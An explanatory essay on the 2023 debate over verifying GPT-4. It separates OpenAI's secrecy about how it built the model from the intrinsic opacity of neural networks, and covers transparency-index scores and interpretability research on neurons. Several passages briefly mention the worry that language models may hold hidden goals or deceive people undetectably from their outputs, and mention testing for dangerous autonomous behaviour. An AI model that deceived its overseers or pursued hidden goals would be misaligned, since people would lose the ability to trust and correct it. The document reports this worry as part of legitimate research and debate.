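# Corporate secrecy and neural-network opacity in the 2023 arguments about verifying GPT-4

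## What were the two complaints about GPT-4?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023. It accepted images as well as text and did much better on exams than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%.

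One complaint about GPT-4's release was that OpenAI had not disclosed how it built the model. The other was that nobody, including OpenAI, could interpret the model's computations. People called both a "black box" problem and often argued them as one. But a company can end its secrecy at any time by publishing, whereas publishing a neural network does not enable anyone to interpret it.

### What a model consists of

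A neural network performs a very long series of simple calculations. Software turns the user's text into numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 3 might multiply them by 0.5 and −1. The sum is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 3 = −2. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero, so the unit would pass on 0. If the −1 were changed to 1, it would pass on 4.

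The 0.5 and the −1 are weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever anyone types. The 0 and the 4 are activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes for each input. The architecture is the kind of network, its size, and how its parts connect. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design that most language models share. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). OpenAI did not disclose how many GPT-4 has.

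Training data is the text (and, for GPT-4, images) that the network learns from. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a document, and an automatic procedure then nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. No engineer picks the value of any weight. This first stage produces a base model, which only predicts text. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of answers to push a model towards the kind they prefer.

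A model's weights can be stored in a file. GPT-3's would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Activations exist only while the network is running, so recording them requires control of the machine that runs it. An architecture is a description that a developer can publish in a paper. Training data is a very large collection of documents that the developer can publish, describe or keep private. OpenAI licensed part of GPT-4's training data from other companies and may not have been free to share that part.

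Members of the public had only query access to GPT-4, meaning they could send it inputs and see its outputs. Someone with weight access has a copy of the model's weights, and can also inspect its activations and alter the model.

### Two complaints under one name

The first complaint is about corporate secrecy. Outsiders do not know how a developer built a model or what the model contains because the developer chooses not to say. OpenAI's report included two sentences on how it made GPT-4, and the company declined to say more.

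OpenAI withheld how it had made GPT-4 but disclosed a good deal about how the model behaved in OpenAI's own tests. The same report has pages of test scores and a section on what the model gets wrong. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the whole series, credits OpenAI with transparency about the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its habit of making things up, the limited amount of text it could take into account at once, and its inability to learn from experience after release.

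The second complaint is about intrinsic opacity, which means that people do not know why a model behaves as it does even when they can see every number in it. A full copy of GPT-4's weights would be a list of numbers like the 0.5 and the −1 above, but immensely longer.

The phrase "black box" covers both complaints. Some years before GPT-4, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin wrote in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that a black box could be either a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend" or one that is proprietary. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2019 and is usually cited by that date.) Deep neural networks tend to be the complicated kind. Rudin mentions one that read chest X-rays and relied on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of X-ray machine and has no bearing on the patient's lungs. Its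 researchers had access to the whole network but still had to discover what it was doing.

Before modern AI, programs could already be too complicated to understand, even when nothing about them was secret. An essay in Eurozine describes a conversation that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published in 1987, in which the moderator remarked that complex programs were often impenetrable even to the people who had written them. Those programmers then fell back on a "black box" model and just looked at what came out for a given input.

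Rudin adds that some models are black boxes in both senses. She notes that people can try to analyse the parts of a complicated public model, since they at least know its form and which variables go into it, but they may not even be able to query a simple proprietary one. She also argues that secrecy can lead to complexity, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret model, which gives its owner a reason to make it more complicated. The two are therefore not wholly unrelated, but this incentive probably explains little about GPT-4. Meta used the same broad design for LLaMA, a language model whose weights it made available to researchers in February 2023, and a company that shares its weights has no need to hide how its model works by making it complicated.

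### Why the remedy depends on the kind of opacity

The best-known attempt to distinguish kinds of opacity in machine learning is a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. She identified three. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how these systems work, by mathematical optimisation over a huge number of variables at once, and how people reason, by considering a few things at a time. Burrell complained that people failed to distinguish the three, and she separated them because the remedy that will help depends on which form is present.

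*What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, admits to having conflated them too, and then goes through the remedies. Deliberate secrecy should in principle be the easiest to deal with, because people create it and can undo it. Legislators can change the laws that protect trade secrets or, if full publication would let people game the system, appoint auditors to inspect it on the public's behalf. The remedies for illiteracy are teaching and journalists who can translate. For the mismatch, the only remedy the post offers is to redesign the system so that it no longer relies on the unreadable part, which is hard once the system is in use.

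Although users' technical illiteracy is a real problem, we can leave it out of the discussion of GPT-4 because both complaints would still apply if every user were a trained engineer.

In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015) defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", the definition that fits secrecy best. He was writing about credit bureaus, search engines and banks, and he traced their opacity to physical and technical barriers, legal duties of confidentiality, and obfuscation, as when a firm answers a request for information with 30 million pages of documents. Somebody is doing each of these things on purpose and could stop, which makes the incomprehensibility remediable. The definition therefore does not cover intrinsic opacity, where no one is withholding the answer.

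Pasquale warned that banks had responded to disclosure rules by making their transactions ever more convoluted, and he wanted regulators to limit this added complexity. For technology companies, he thought, "complexity is not as important as secrecy". That may well have been true of the search engines he was writing about, but it is much less obviously true of a model like GPT-4. A 2016 post on the LSE Media Policy Project blog comes closer to the problem with GPT-4. It argues that even if the algorithms "transcend all understanding", people can still inspect the data that go in, restrict where the algorithms operate and set standards for what comes out. Disclosure therefore keeps some of its value even when nobody can understand the model.

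Kinds of opacity can be distinguished by who lacks the information. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, gives the example of a bank whose software rejects a credit card application. If the bank could find out the reason but doesn't tell the applicant, he calls the opacity shallow. If the bank's own analysts don't know the reason either, he calls it standard, or black-box, opacity. GPT-4 is opaque in both ways. OpenAI's engineers knew how many weights it has, but the public did not. The engineers were not much better placed than anyone else to explain why it gave one answer rather than another. The philosopher Innerarity (2021), in *Making the black box society transparent*, holds that nobody can assess a demand for transparency before separating the kinds of non-transparency. GPT-4 supports his view, since it would be easy for OpenAI to disclose the number of weights but may be impossible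 for it to explain a particular answer.

### Four models in a grid

Since a model can be secret or disclosed, and readable or unreadable, there are four combinations, and each has real examples.

| | People can read it | People cannot read it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | A published rule list (CORELS) | LLaMA |
| Secret | COMPAS; probably many credit-scoring formulas | GPT-4 |

CORELS is an algorithm that searches data for short lists of if-then rules. Rudin prints one list that it produced from Florida records to predict whether police will arrest a person within two years. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the entire model, so a defendant could check the result by hand.

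COMPAS, a proprietary model, does the same job, and American courts use it in bail and parole decisions. Rudin found it about as accurate as the rule list above. She infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner published it, even though it uses more than 130 factors. Because the formula is secret, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores. That model depended on race, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks the inference was unsound because age and criminal history correlate with race, so an imitation can depend on race even if the original does not. Publishing the formula would show whether it includes race.

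If the owners of the two secret models published them, COMPAS would move up to join the rule list, and the argument over whether it uses race as an input would end. GPT-4 would move up to join LLaMA, in the column where people may be unable to explain a model's answers even when they have the complete model.

The grid is crude. A company can disclose some parts of a model and not others, and it can choose who receives them. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to researchers, while OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results but kept its weights secret. Readability is also a matter of degree, and a model with 130 factors is hard to read. Outsiders cannot even tell which column some secret models belong in. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google showed air-quality readings from a company called BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated dangerously bad air as good. Rudin concludes that the public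 will never find out how it went so wrong. GPT-4's column is clear because OpenAI said that the model was a Transformer.

### What it would take to verify a claim

Verifying a claim about a model here means establishing it by a method that others can check and whose possible error they know. This does not require understanding the model's internals. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) point out in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that people can establish trust in a method without understanding how it works, a familiar point about scientific instruments such as microscopes. If a tool gives the right result consistently enough over a stated range of conditions, people can call it reliable over that range. But they add that scientists should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide an independent check on the results. Whether anyone can verify a claim about GPT-4 therefore depends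 on the claim and on whether there is anything to check it against.

A performance claim says how well a model does on specified tasks, such as GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. OpenAI took its exam questions from publicly available materials and ran them on the version of the model that had been trained with human feedback. An outsider with query access to that version could give it the same exam and mark the answers. Other performance claims are harder to repeat. OpenAI ran most standard academic benchmarks on the base model, which was not the version released to the public. It also reported that people preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts. An outsider can calculate the sampling error from those figures, about 1.2 percentage points either way at the 95% level, but can't redo the comparison without the prompts, which came from OpenAI's own users.

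A provenance claim describes the data, model size, computing power or training method a developer used to make a model. "We did no specific training for these exams" is a provenance claim, and querying the model cannot confirm it. Another is OpenAI's claim that it predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is training computing power and a, b and c are constants. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the published chart shows GPT-4 landing on the curve. But readers cannot reproduce the fit, because the chart gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's and the test text was OpenAI's internal code.

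Performance claims often depend on provenance claims. A high exam score is weaker evidence of ability if the model saw the questions in training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the exam problems, so it scored each exam again without those problems and reported the lower of the two results. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. These precautions are sensible, but only someone with the training data can check them, so an outsider who confirms a score still has to rely on OpenAI's account of which questions GPT-4 had already seen.

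An alignment claim is a claim that a model pursues what its developers and users intend, in untested situations as well as tested ones. In its report, OpenAI uses "alignment" for the stage of training after the base model, and says this stage improved results on measures of factuality and adherence to desired behaviour. That is a performance claim, because it concerns test results. If testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests, drawn at random from the kind that users actually send, and it refuses every one, they can say with 95% confidence that it complies with fewer than about 0.3% of such requests. But the calculation doesn't apply to requests unlike any in the sample, which an alignment claim would also cover.

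## What did OpenAI withhold, and why?

In one sentence of its 98-page report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to give details of the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

OpenAI disclosed little about how it made GPT-4 beyond saying that it is a Transformer trained first on publicly available data, such as internet text, and licensed data, and then on human feedback. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a paper from the same month, the report lacked almost all the details readers would need to understand the architecture.

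### How GPT-3 compares

In 2020, OpenAI had answered most of these questions about GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues. "Tokens" in the table are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | Transformer with 96 layers; the width of each layer and other dimensions | Transformer |
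| Training text | Five sources, with the size and share of each; 300 billion tokens in all | "Publicly available" and licensed data; amount withheld |
| Computing power for training | 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | Microsoft's cloud; type and number of chips withheld |
| The weights themselves | Withheld | Withheld |

Readers could check GPT-3's published numbers against one another. Training a network of this kind takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. With 175 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.15 × 10²³ operations, very close to the published figure. Anyone who knows two of the three quantities can estimate the third, so a company that wants to hide a model's size must also hide either the amount of computation or the amount of data, and OpenAI withheld all three for GPT-4.

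GPT-3 was hardly an open model, though. Outsiders could only query it, and OpenAI described two of its five training text sources only as collections of books from the internet. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020 but published a fairly full description of how it had produced them, whereas in 2023 it withheld both the weights and such a description for GPT-4.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-4

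Much of the report consists of test results. Another part concerns prediction. Besides forecasting GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI forecast how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a public set of exercises in writing short Python functions. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted the formula

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where C is training computing power and α and k are positive constants. The left side is the average, over a group of problems, of the logarithm of the model's success rate, with the sign reversed so that a smaller number means a better model. If k were 0.3, a tenfold increase in computing power would halve that number, and a model that solved each problem a quarter of the time would then solve each one half the time. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training finished. They were accurate for most groups of problems,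 although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. This tells outsiders that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's abilities, but it gives a competitor little help in building the model.

The report also includes a "system card", a long account of the model's risks and what OpenAI did about them. It shows harmful answers from an early version of GPT-4 beside the released version's answers. It describes how OpenAI used automatic classifiers and a word list to remove some erotic text from the training data. It also explains that OpenAI supplemented the training on human feedback by having copies of GPT-4 classify the model's answers, then rewarding the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. The card describes the general method, but not how much feedback OpenAI collected or what it spent on this stage.

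OpenAI's staff told journalists slightly more. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the model was more accurate partly because it was larger and had learned from more data (Kahn 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*). Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, said in the same article that OpenAI had spent about six months on further training after the first stage. This training used feedback, some of it from ChatGPT users, and simulated conversations generated by GPT-4 itself. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, was less forthcoming. When Kahn asked how OpenAI had made the model less likely to make things up, he replied, "We just teach it not to hallucinate."

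### GPT-4's score for transparency

In October 2023, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they have made public. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, cited OpenAI as an example of the industry becoming less transparent.

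GPT-4 nevertheless did fairly well. Fortune (2023) reported that it scored 48, when the average was 37 and the best of the ten companies scored 54. Only about a third of the questions concern how a developer built its model. The others cover the finished model and its distribution, about which OpenAI had published a good deal.

GPT-4's entry in the second edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), has a reason beside each mark. The marks add up to 49: 7 out of 32 for how OpenAI built the model, 20 out of 33 for the model itself, and 22 out of 35 for its distribution and use. The questions closest to the dispute fall into these groups:

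| Subject | Points | What earned them | What OpenAI left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 2 of 10 | How it curated the data and filtered out harmful text | Size, sources, copyright status |
| Work on the data | 1 of 7 | Protections for workers | Employers, countries, wages, partner companies |
| Computing power and its effects | 1 of 7 | Owner of the hardware | Amount of computing, number of chips, duration, energy, carbon |
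| Training method | 2 of 4 | The stages and their purposes | Software, other dependencies |
| Basic facts about the model | 3 of 6 | Types of input and output, a central document | Size, components, architecture |
| Capabilities | 5 of 5 | Descriptions, demonstrations and tests | |
| Risks and limitations | 6 of 10 | Descriptions, examples, some outside testing | Rigorous measurements of harm |

OpenAI withheld much more than the five items listed in its refusal. In Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the human labour behind GPT-4 nor the emissions from training it. The index supports both objections, except that OpenAI earned the point for worker protections with a footnote on its general practices.

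Individual marks are debatable. OpenAI received a point for capability tests that outsiders could repeat, because many were standard public benchmarks. But it had run most of those benchmarks on the base model, which outsiders could not use. It received no point for disclosing whether it had added artificial data, although Lowe had told Kahn that it had, in the later stages of training. The separate answers are more informative than the total, which is a rough guide.

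Between the first two editions, GPT-4's score rose by one point while the average rose from 37 to 58, so GPT-4 went from 11 points above the average to 9 below it. For the second edition, the researchers had asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies released new information on an average of 16.6 questions. OpenAI's entry has new information on one question, where the company explained that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was not accurate enough.

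In the latest edition, from December 2025, OpenAI's score fell 14 points to 35, below an average that Wan and colleagues put at about 41. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to fifth. Anthropic, a rival that also keeps its weights secret, earned all but two of the points that OpenAI did, and several more. The two exceptions concerned rewards for reporting flaws and the retention of users' data.

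Part of OpenAI's 14-point fall on the transparency index comes from stricter questions. In 2024 a company could earn separate points for stating what kinds of input and output its model handled. The 2025 edition combines these with size, components and architecture in a single question, and a company that omits any of them gets no points for it. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), OpenAI was one of six companies that scored no points for information about the model. The drop is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI disclosed less than before.

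OpenAI's scores of zero are better evidence that it had not resumed the disclosures it made for GPT-3. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the data for its newer model o3 came from the public internet, partner companies, and users, trainers and researchers. This is about as general as its account of GPT-4's data, and the Stanford team scored OpenAI zero on explaining how it acquired the data.

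OpenAI's competitors now publish in a similar way. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent that influenced the whole industry by publishing test results, risks and limitations together. Companies typically publish many test results, but in the 2025 index, Wan and colleagues found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests.

### The reasons Sutskever gave

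Sutskever explained the secrecy in two interviews just after the release. He told Kahn that the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment", and that OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He said safety would become an important reason later, once models had more dangerous capabilities.

Sutskever also ranked competition above safety in an interview for The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He said that GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to produce and that many companies wanted to do the same. He described safety as "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but said this would change because at some point it would be quite easy to cause a great deal of harm with such models.

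Vincent also asked why OpenAI had changed course after promising at its founding in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others. Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, would be extremely powerful, it made no sense to open-source it. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

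That answer addresses a bigger step than his critics were mostly asking for. Open-sourcing a model usually means giving the public its weights and the code to run it. A company can describe its training data or state a model's size without doing that, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, so an argument against releasing weights doesn't automatically justify withholding a description.

### The safety case for withholding the description

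There is also a safety case for withholding the description. A company that serves a model from its own computers can monitor its use, ban people who abuse it and change its behaviour when it finds a fault. Another developer who builds an equally capable model may do none of this. The more OpenAI publishes about its method, the less that developer has to spend on experiments. Even a list of failed experiments would help, since each large training run is expensive. If OpenAI later discovered that such models were more dangerous than it had thought, it could not take the information back.

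The argument also gives developers a reason to stop publishing early. A method that produces a fairly safe model today may, with more computing power, produce a dangerous one in two years. If a developer waits until its models are clearly dangerous, competitors will already have most of the method.

If several companies are racing closely, each has a reason to shorten its safety testing. OpenAI discussed this danger in the system card and said it had asked forecasters how the way it released GPT-4 might affect it. They predicted that releasing it later and with quieter publicity would slow the race. So OpenAI had raised the concern independently of Sutskever's reply to his critics, in which he ranked it second.

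Some outsiders thought OpenAI had good reasons for not sharing more. One was Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who told Vincent she worried that AI capabilities were advancing faster than society could adapt. But she also worried about the concentration of power, and thought individual companies should not make such decisions alone. She wanted agreed rules and a larger role for independent third parties in judging a model's risks and whether to release it.

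The argument that disclosure would save competitors work is strongest for the training method and the details of the architecture. It has some force for energy use, from which an engineer could estimate the computing power and then perhaps the model's size. It has almost none for the wages of the people who labelled the data, or for whether the data included copyrighted books, because OpenAI could have published those facts without making GPT-4 much easier to copy.

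Secrecy also creates safety risks. William Falcon, the head of the software company Lightning AI, asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Ben Schmidt, vice president of information design at the company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people needed to know what assumptions a model contained to decide where not to use it. He compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car whose makers had never trained it in snow. Sutskever conceded that the case for wider study of models as a way to develop safeguards had merit, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems. Such access lets researchers find faults by experiment, but Schmidt wanted to know where to look for them before they caused harm.

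### Doubts about the motive

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought the appeal to safety made no sense. In a tweet that Vice quoted, he wrote that others with the resources could do what OpenAI was doing, and said of the company, "They are just protecting their place in the market."

The charge of self-interest adds little, since Sutskever had already called competition the main reason. If, as Riedl's argument assumes, any well-funded laboratory could build a GPT-4, secrecy would not keep the technology from such laboratories. But it might still delay them, and the safety case requires only a delay. Riedl's point is a stronger objection to the idea that secrecy could prevent dangerous models altogether, which Sutskever didn't claim.

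Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only reasons, because hiding the training data also made it harder to sue the company for using other people's work. He had in mind the recent example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a public dataset called LAION-5B. Artists could search that dataset for their own pictures, and some of them were suing the generator's maker, Stability AI. OpenAI had not released GPT-4's training data, so people could not search it for their work.

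Vincent asked Sutskever about legal liability. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data included no pirated material.

The comparison with parameters is only partly convincing. The choice and preparation of data do affect how good a model is, so a competitor would want to know how OpenAI did both. But OpenAI could have given the copyright status of broad categories of data without revealing those methods, and the Stanford team gave it no points for copyright status, licences or steps to reduce copyrighted material. Its silence fits Schmidt's suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a company with lawful data might also stay silent on its lawyers' advice or to hide its sources from competitors. Despite the secrecy,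 groups of authors and *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI over training data by the end of 2023.

### The promise to third parties

OpenAI might have softened the refusal by saying in the report that it planned to make "further technical details available to additional third parties". They would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

This commitment was weaker than Whittlestone's proposal. OpenAI would choose the advisers, and they would have no power to decide anything. OpenAI named nobody, set no date and did not promise to publish their advice, so it could have kept its commitment with a confidential briefing.

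There seems to be no public record that OpenAI kept its promise to share technical details of GPT-4. The company may have briefed someone privately, but it has not announced this, and no adviser appears to have published an account. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, but this work came before the promise and concerned the model's behaviour, not its technical details. One group, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI risks, examined whether early versions could act autonomously in dangerous ways. It could query those versions but could not train them further, and it did not have the final model.

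OpenAI still had not disclosed GPT-4's size, architecture, training data or computing power when the Stanford team published the model's entry in May 2024, fourteen months after the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in reply to a question at an MIT event in April 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. OpenAI has not confirmed any of the rumours about the model's architecture. In the copyright cases, it let the plaintiffs' lawyers inspect training data, but under confidentiality rules that prevented them from telling the public what they found.

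## Could OpenAI itself read what GPT-4 computes?

OpenAI's engineers could look up any weight in GPT-4 and record every activation while the model ran, but they could only partly explain its answers. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 and again in 2024, and its experiments give some idea of how much it could not explain.

### A network small enough to read

A simple network might have two inputs, a and b, and two units in the middle, which researchers usually call neurons. The first neuron multiplies a by 1 and b by −1, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero to get its activation. The second neuron does the same with weights of −1 and 1. The network's output is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by 1.

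If a is 7 and b is 3, the first neuron's activation is 4. The second neuron's sum is −4, so its activation is 0, and the output is 4. If a is 3 and b is 7, the two activations trade places and the output is 4 again. In general:

output = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a) = |a − b|

The network computes the distance between two numbers. Anyone who knows this can predict its output for inputs nobody has tried, and be sure the output will never be negative. They can also say what each part is for. The first neuron handles cases where a is larger, and the second handles cases where b is larger.

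The weights are just the list 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, and a person had to recognise that they compute a distance. Other lists give the same outputs, such as 2, −2, −1, 1, 0.5, 1, which doubles the first neuron's two incoming weights and halves the weight on its activation. An explanation of the network has to state a rule, such as that it computes a distance, and that rule doesn't appear anywhere in the list.

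### Why large networks are harder

The largest version of Meta's LLaMA has 65 billion weights. A person who read one every second, without sleeping, would need about 2,060 years. A computer can go through the whole file quickly, so the greater problem is that nobody knows what it should look for. Each neuron in the small network has one job, but in a language model one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept often involves many neurons.

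Suppose a network uses two neurons to track what kind of text it is processing. French text adds 2 to the first neuron's activation and 1 to the second's, while legal text adds 1 to the first and 2 to the second. A researcher who watches only the first neuron will see it respond to both French novels and English contracts, and no single description will fit it. A researcher who watches both neurons can still decipher them, because only a French contract produces activations of 3 and 3. But if recipes add 3 to each neuron, activations of 3 and 3 could come from either a French contract or an English recipe.

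Researchers call this kind of overlap superposition. It lets a network represent more concepts than it has neurons, and it causes little confusion as long as the overlapping concepts rarely occur together. This is usually the case, because any one passage of text involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned. In the example, we also knew what each kind of text adds. A researcher studying a real model has only the activations, and must work out what each concept adds without knowing how many concepts there are.

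*Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, an April 2025 article in Quanta Magazine, compares researchers' position to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that they can also change whatever they like. For example, they can record some of a model's activations on one prompt and insert them into its processing of a second prompt to see how the answer changes.

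The results are often confusing. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, researchers can sometimes change what it does with that concept by altering a different place. Some models contain many groups of components that do exactly the same thing. In others, when researchers switched off one part, other parts took over its function. So if disabling a component doesn't change a model's answers, researchers can't conclude that the component was doing nothing.

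### What witnesses said in 2023

Soon after GPT-4's release, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that he had asked Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft whether GPT-4 had developed its own internal goals, and that Bubeck had answered, "We have no idea."

In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate in July 2023, Russell thought it reasonable to expect that language models have goals, but said that "we have no way to find out what they are". He reasoned that people choose their words with some purpose, such as selling a product or persuading a voter, and that training pushes a model to imitate those choices. A model might do this partly by acquiring something like the purposes, which a conversation could then activate. These purposes could conflict, so the same model could try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that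 it is a hoax.

Bubeck was a good witness to GPT-4's behaviour but a much weaker one to what went on inside it. He led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research, and he and his colleagues had tested the model before its release for the paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he described using the Playground, OpenAI's web page for sending prompts to its models, to ask GPT-4 for code that would draw a unicorn. He also said that he and his colleagues didn't know exactly what data the model had learned from. Because GPT-4 knew a code that the creators of BIG-bench had hidden in their tests, he believed that the data included those tests, which OpenAI's staff could check by searching the data.

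Bubeck's team had an advantage over the public because it could query versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still training, and it saw the model's unicorn drawings improve as training went on. But this was still query access, and nothing Bubeck described in the interview required the model's weights or activations.

His "we" therefore does not necessarily include OpenAI. A Microsoft researcher who had seen only GPT-4's outputs would have had no idea about its internal goals even if OpenAI's engineers had known them. The exchange alone fits corporate secrecy and intrinsic opacity equally well. Critics who quote it to show that nobody understood GPT-4 need other evidence about what the people with access to the weights understood.

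When CNN asked Russell in May 2023 whether companies should have to be transparent about what was inside the black box, he replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the companies didn't understand it either. He said that they could publish a trillion parameters, and that several models were already public, but that this would not help anyone who could not understand how the models worked. The trillion was an illustrative round number. Russell had no inside knowledge of GPT-4 and was relying on the general state of the science.

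Bowman (2023), who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's rivals, agreed with him about the science. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* set out views that Bowman believed were fairly widely shared among the people who develop these models, most of them in private laboratories. As of early 2023, he wrote, no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model was using when it produced an output. Techniques that had seemed to offer insight had often turned out to be badly misleading. Asking the model was not a safe alternative, because its explanation of an answer may not match the process that produced it.

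Bowman acknowledged that researchers had some coarse tools for testing whether a model represents a particular kind of information. For example, researchers had trained a model on lists of moves from a board game, without showing it the board, and had found that its activations represented the state of the board after each move. But they had to know what they were looking for. They could test for the board because they knew what it should look like after each move, whereas nobody has a comparable record of what a model's goals should look like.

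Bowman also argued that any precise explanation of a large model's behaviour would be too complex for a human to understand, because the model has hundreds of billions of connections. This argument is less convincing, since people understand many complicated things through summaries that leave out most of the detail, and a summary of a network could be short and still accurate, as |a − b| is. Researchers will have to find out by trying whether such summaries exist for the important parts of a large model.

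Bowman might not have known about unpublished methods at OpenAI. But in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI itself wrote of language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* that "our understanding of how they work internally is still very limited". It gave the example that people might find it difficult to tell from a model's outputs whether the model was being deceptive. This is much better evidence than Bubeck's remark, because OpenAI had the weights.

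### OpenAI's study of neurons

OpenAI made that admission when it announced that it was trying a new way to study neural networks. Until then, people had mostly inspected neurons by hand, which is unworkable for a network with tens of billions of weights. OpenAI instead used GPT-4 to inspect the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019.

The procedure had three steps, which The Decoder summarised at the time. First, GPT-4 received passages of text and one neuron's activations on them, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, such as "days of the week". Next, GPT-4 used only this description to guess the neuron's activations on a set of passages. Finally, the researchers scored the description by the correlation between the guessed and real activations, so one that allowed perfect guesses would score 1 and a useless one about 0.

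OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them, well under 1%, scored 0.8 or higher. OpenAI said that the "vast majority" scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that the method worked less well on larger models. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did.

Even the high scores were less impressive than they looked. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 descriptions they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they collected sentences that should activate the neuron if the description was right, and searched a large body of text for passages that did activate it. The neurons responded in 64% of the cases where the descriptions predicted they would, and the descriptions covered only half of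 the cases in which the neurons responded. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping, but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

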